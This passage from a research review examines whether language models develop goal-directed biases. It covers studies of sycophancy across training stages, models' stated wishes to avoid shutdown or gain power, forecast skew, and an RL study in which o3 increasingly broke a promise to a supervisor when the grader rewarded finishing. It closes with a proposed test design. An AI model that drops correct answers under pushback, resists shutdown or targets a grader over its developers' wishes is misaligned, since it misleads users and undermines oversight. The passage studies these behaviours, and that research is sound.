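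In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) partly resolve this by separating two behaviours. They tested 13 versions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from base models to released assistants, on multiple-choice questions. In one test, a sentence before the question claimed that a wrong answer was right. They measured how far this claim shifted the log-odds between the right answer and the wrong one, because a count of changed answers also depends on the model's initial confidence.

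Every base model already gave some sources more weight than others. A professor's claim moved the answer further than a claim by a stranger who was usually wrong. Yao and colleagues checked ten such comparisons in each base model and its released descendants, on four datasets, and the direction matched in 196 of 200 cases. A predictor should give a professor more weight if professors are right more often in the text it learned from. But merely stating that B was one of the options had at least half as much effect as the professor's claim. That statement gives no evidence about which answer is right, so the effect is probably an error. It moves the answer toward whatever the prompt mentions, which is hard to explain as a goal of the model.

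In the other test, the model answered first and the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that could be tested mostly kept their correct answers, especially those given with high confidence. Every post-trained model gave up correct answers more often than its base model did. When the user named a different answer, several of the released assistants switched to it almost regardless of their initial confidence.

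Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 lines of models through 741 stages of training. They gave each model a moral question, wrote its first verdict for it, and had the user disagree. In most lines, the models already yielded before post-training. This is more yielding at that stage than Yao and colleagues found, perhaps partly because abandoning a verdict that someone else wrote may be easier than abandoning one's own answer.

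The timing suggests that the training text is a cause. In OLMo-3 7B, an open model, an opposing opinion at first raised the chance that the model would change its verdict by 24 percentage points more than a neutral remark did. This difference rose to 59 points within 2,000 steps of the developers adding data that contained instructions. In Apertus 8B, the difference stayed small until supervised fine-tuning. Modern "base" models may therefore have learned from assistant-like text before post-training begins.

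Huang and Cai also recorded which questions each model gave in on. In most model lines, this pattern kept changing during pretraining, and the base model's pattern predicted little of the released model's. A stable goal of pleasing users on certain subjects would probably produce a steadier pattern. None of these studies compares the models' probabilities with how often people agree in similar conversations. That comparison is needed to distinguish imitation from bias.

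### Stated wishes to survive

Perez and colleagues also asked models whether they would agree with statements about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Larger models more often said they wanted these things, and training on human ratings increased models' stated desire for self-preservation. Perez and colleagues warn that a model may write "I desire wealth" only because those words are a likely continuation.

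The same applies to statements about survival. If the training text contains many AI characters who resist shutdown, an accurate model asked to speak as an AI will sometimes resist it too, so a stated wish to survive is not evidence that the model departs from accurate prediction. To find such a departure, researchers would have to show that the model overstates the probability of these replies, or that its other predictions change when a forecast could affect whether someone shuts it down.

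### Forecasts of good and bad outcomes

Forecasts offer a more direct test, because a predictor with a preference could overstate the chance of whatever outcome would help to bring about the one it preferred. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, come close to this question. They asked 16 models for the probability that a plan would succeed and, separately, for the probability that it would fail. There were 60 scenarios, on subjects such as business and health. They define

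skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)),

with both probabilities in per cent, and call a positive skew optimism. Fourteen models had a positive skew, from 4.2 to 16.6 points, and two Anthropic models had a negative one. In 11 comparisons of base and post-trained models, post-training lowered the skew of every Qwen model and raised that of every Llama model.

However, the formula simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so overstating failure raises the skew as much as overstating success. A model that gives a start-up a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure seems hopeful, but its skew is −15. The formula therefore measures whether a model overstates both outcomes or understates both, rather than optimism. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge this for GPT-5.4-mini, whose average estimates of success and failure were both above 50%.

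Their results still show that post-training can change how consistent a model's probabilities are. When a scenario stated the true rate, the models repeated it correctly, so the inconsistency arises when they have to estimate. The scenarios have no known outcomes, so nobody can say which of the two estimates is wrong. The study also didn't measure which outcomes the models favour when they have a choice. There seems to be no well-known study from 2025 or 2026 that isolates a bias towards outcomes a model is said to prefer.

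### Reinforcement learning and the grader

The evidence of behaviour aimed at a target is stronger for models trained on rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at several stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was doing what its developers wanted or what would score well with the grader, the automated process that scores its work. The two usually coincide, so ordinary behaviour cannot show which one the model is following.

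The researchers made two copies of the model and trained each further on a different set of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other stated the reverse. They used training instead of a prompt because the model might have disbelieved the claims in a prompt or recognised a test. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

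| Stage of the run | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend across 14 coding tests about harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. The strength of the trend varied between tests, but on average the late model chose what the grader favored more often than the early one did. When the documents instead gave users and developers conflicting preferences and did not mention the grader, the model's choices changed comparatively little over the run, so the trend was not just a growing tendency to follow whatever the documents said.

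Similar documents had a much larger effect later in the run, which imitation of the documents cannot easily explain. The behaviour also changed with the grader's supposed wishes. But this training rewarded the model for its actions and did not rely only on a proper scoring rule. The result shows that a grader's supposed wishes can become a model's target under reinforcement learning, and that researchers can detect this. It gives no direct evidence about a base model trained only with log loss.

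### What a decisive test would compare

A similar swap could test a predictor. Researchers could generate artificial records of loan applicants from a process whose true default probabilities they know, and train a network on them with log loss. Each input would also state, truthfully, how the bank would use the forecasts. For each applicant, let c be +1 if a higher forecast would help to close a certain branch and −1 if a lower one would. Then

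lean = average of c × (stated probability − true probability).

The researchers would next reverse the bank's policy, so that every forecast that had helped to close the branch now helped to keep it open. The true default probabilities would stay the same. Errors caused by scarce data or a restricted model class should mostly stay the same too, so their contribution to the lean would change sign. Errors that served the goal of closing the branch would reverse with the policy, so their contribution would stay positive. Averaging the leans under the two policies would cancel the first kind of error and keep the second.

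If the remaining errors varied by about ten percentage points between applicants, a bias of one point would reach two standard errors after about 400 forecasts. Without the true probabilities, the researchers would have to compare the forecasts with actual defaults and repayments, and could need as many as 10,000 forecasts. They should also deliberately train one network to have the bias, to check that the test detects it.

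For forecasts that influence their own outcomes, the researchers would instead check whether the predictor's choice of fixed point changed when a different bank stood to gain, as in the bank-run example.

The most informative experiment would compare training methods. All networks would begin from the same set of random starting points. Some would train only on fixed records, some would also be selected for their accuracy after deployment, and some would receive rewards from a grader. If only the last two groups were biased towards the goal, that would suggest that feedback from outcomes caused the bias. If networks trained only on fixed records were also biased towards the goal from many starting points, that would be direct evidence against the claim that ordinary training rarely produces goal-directed errors.
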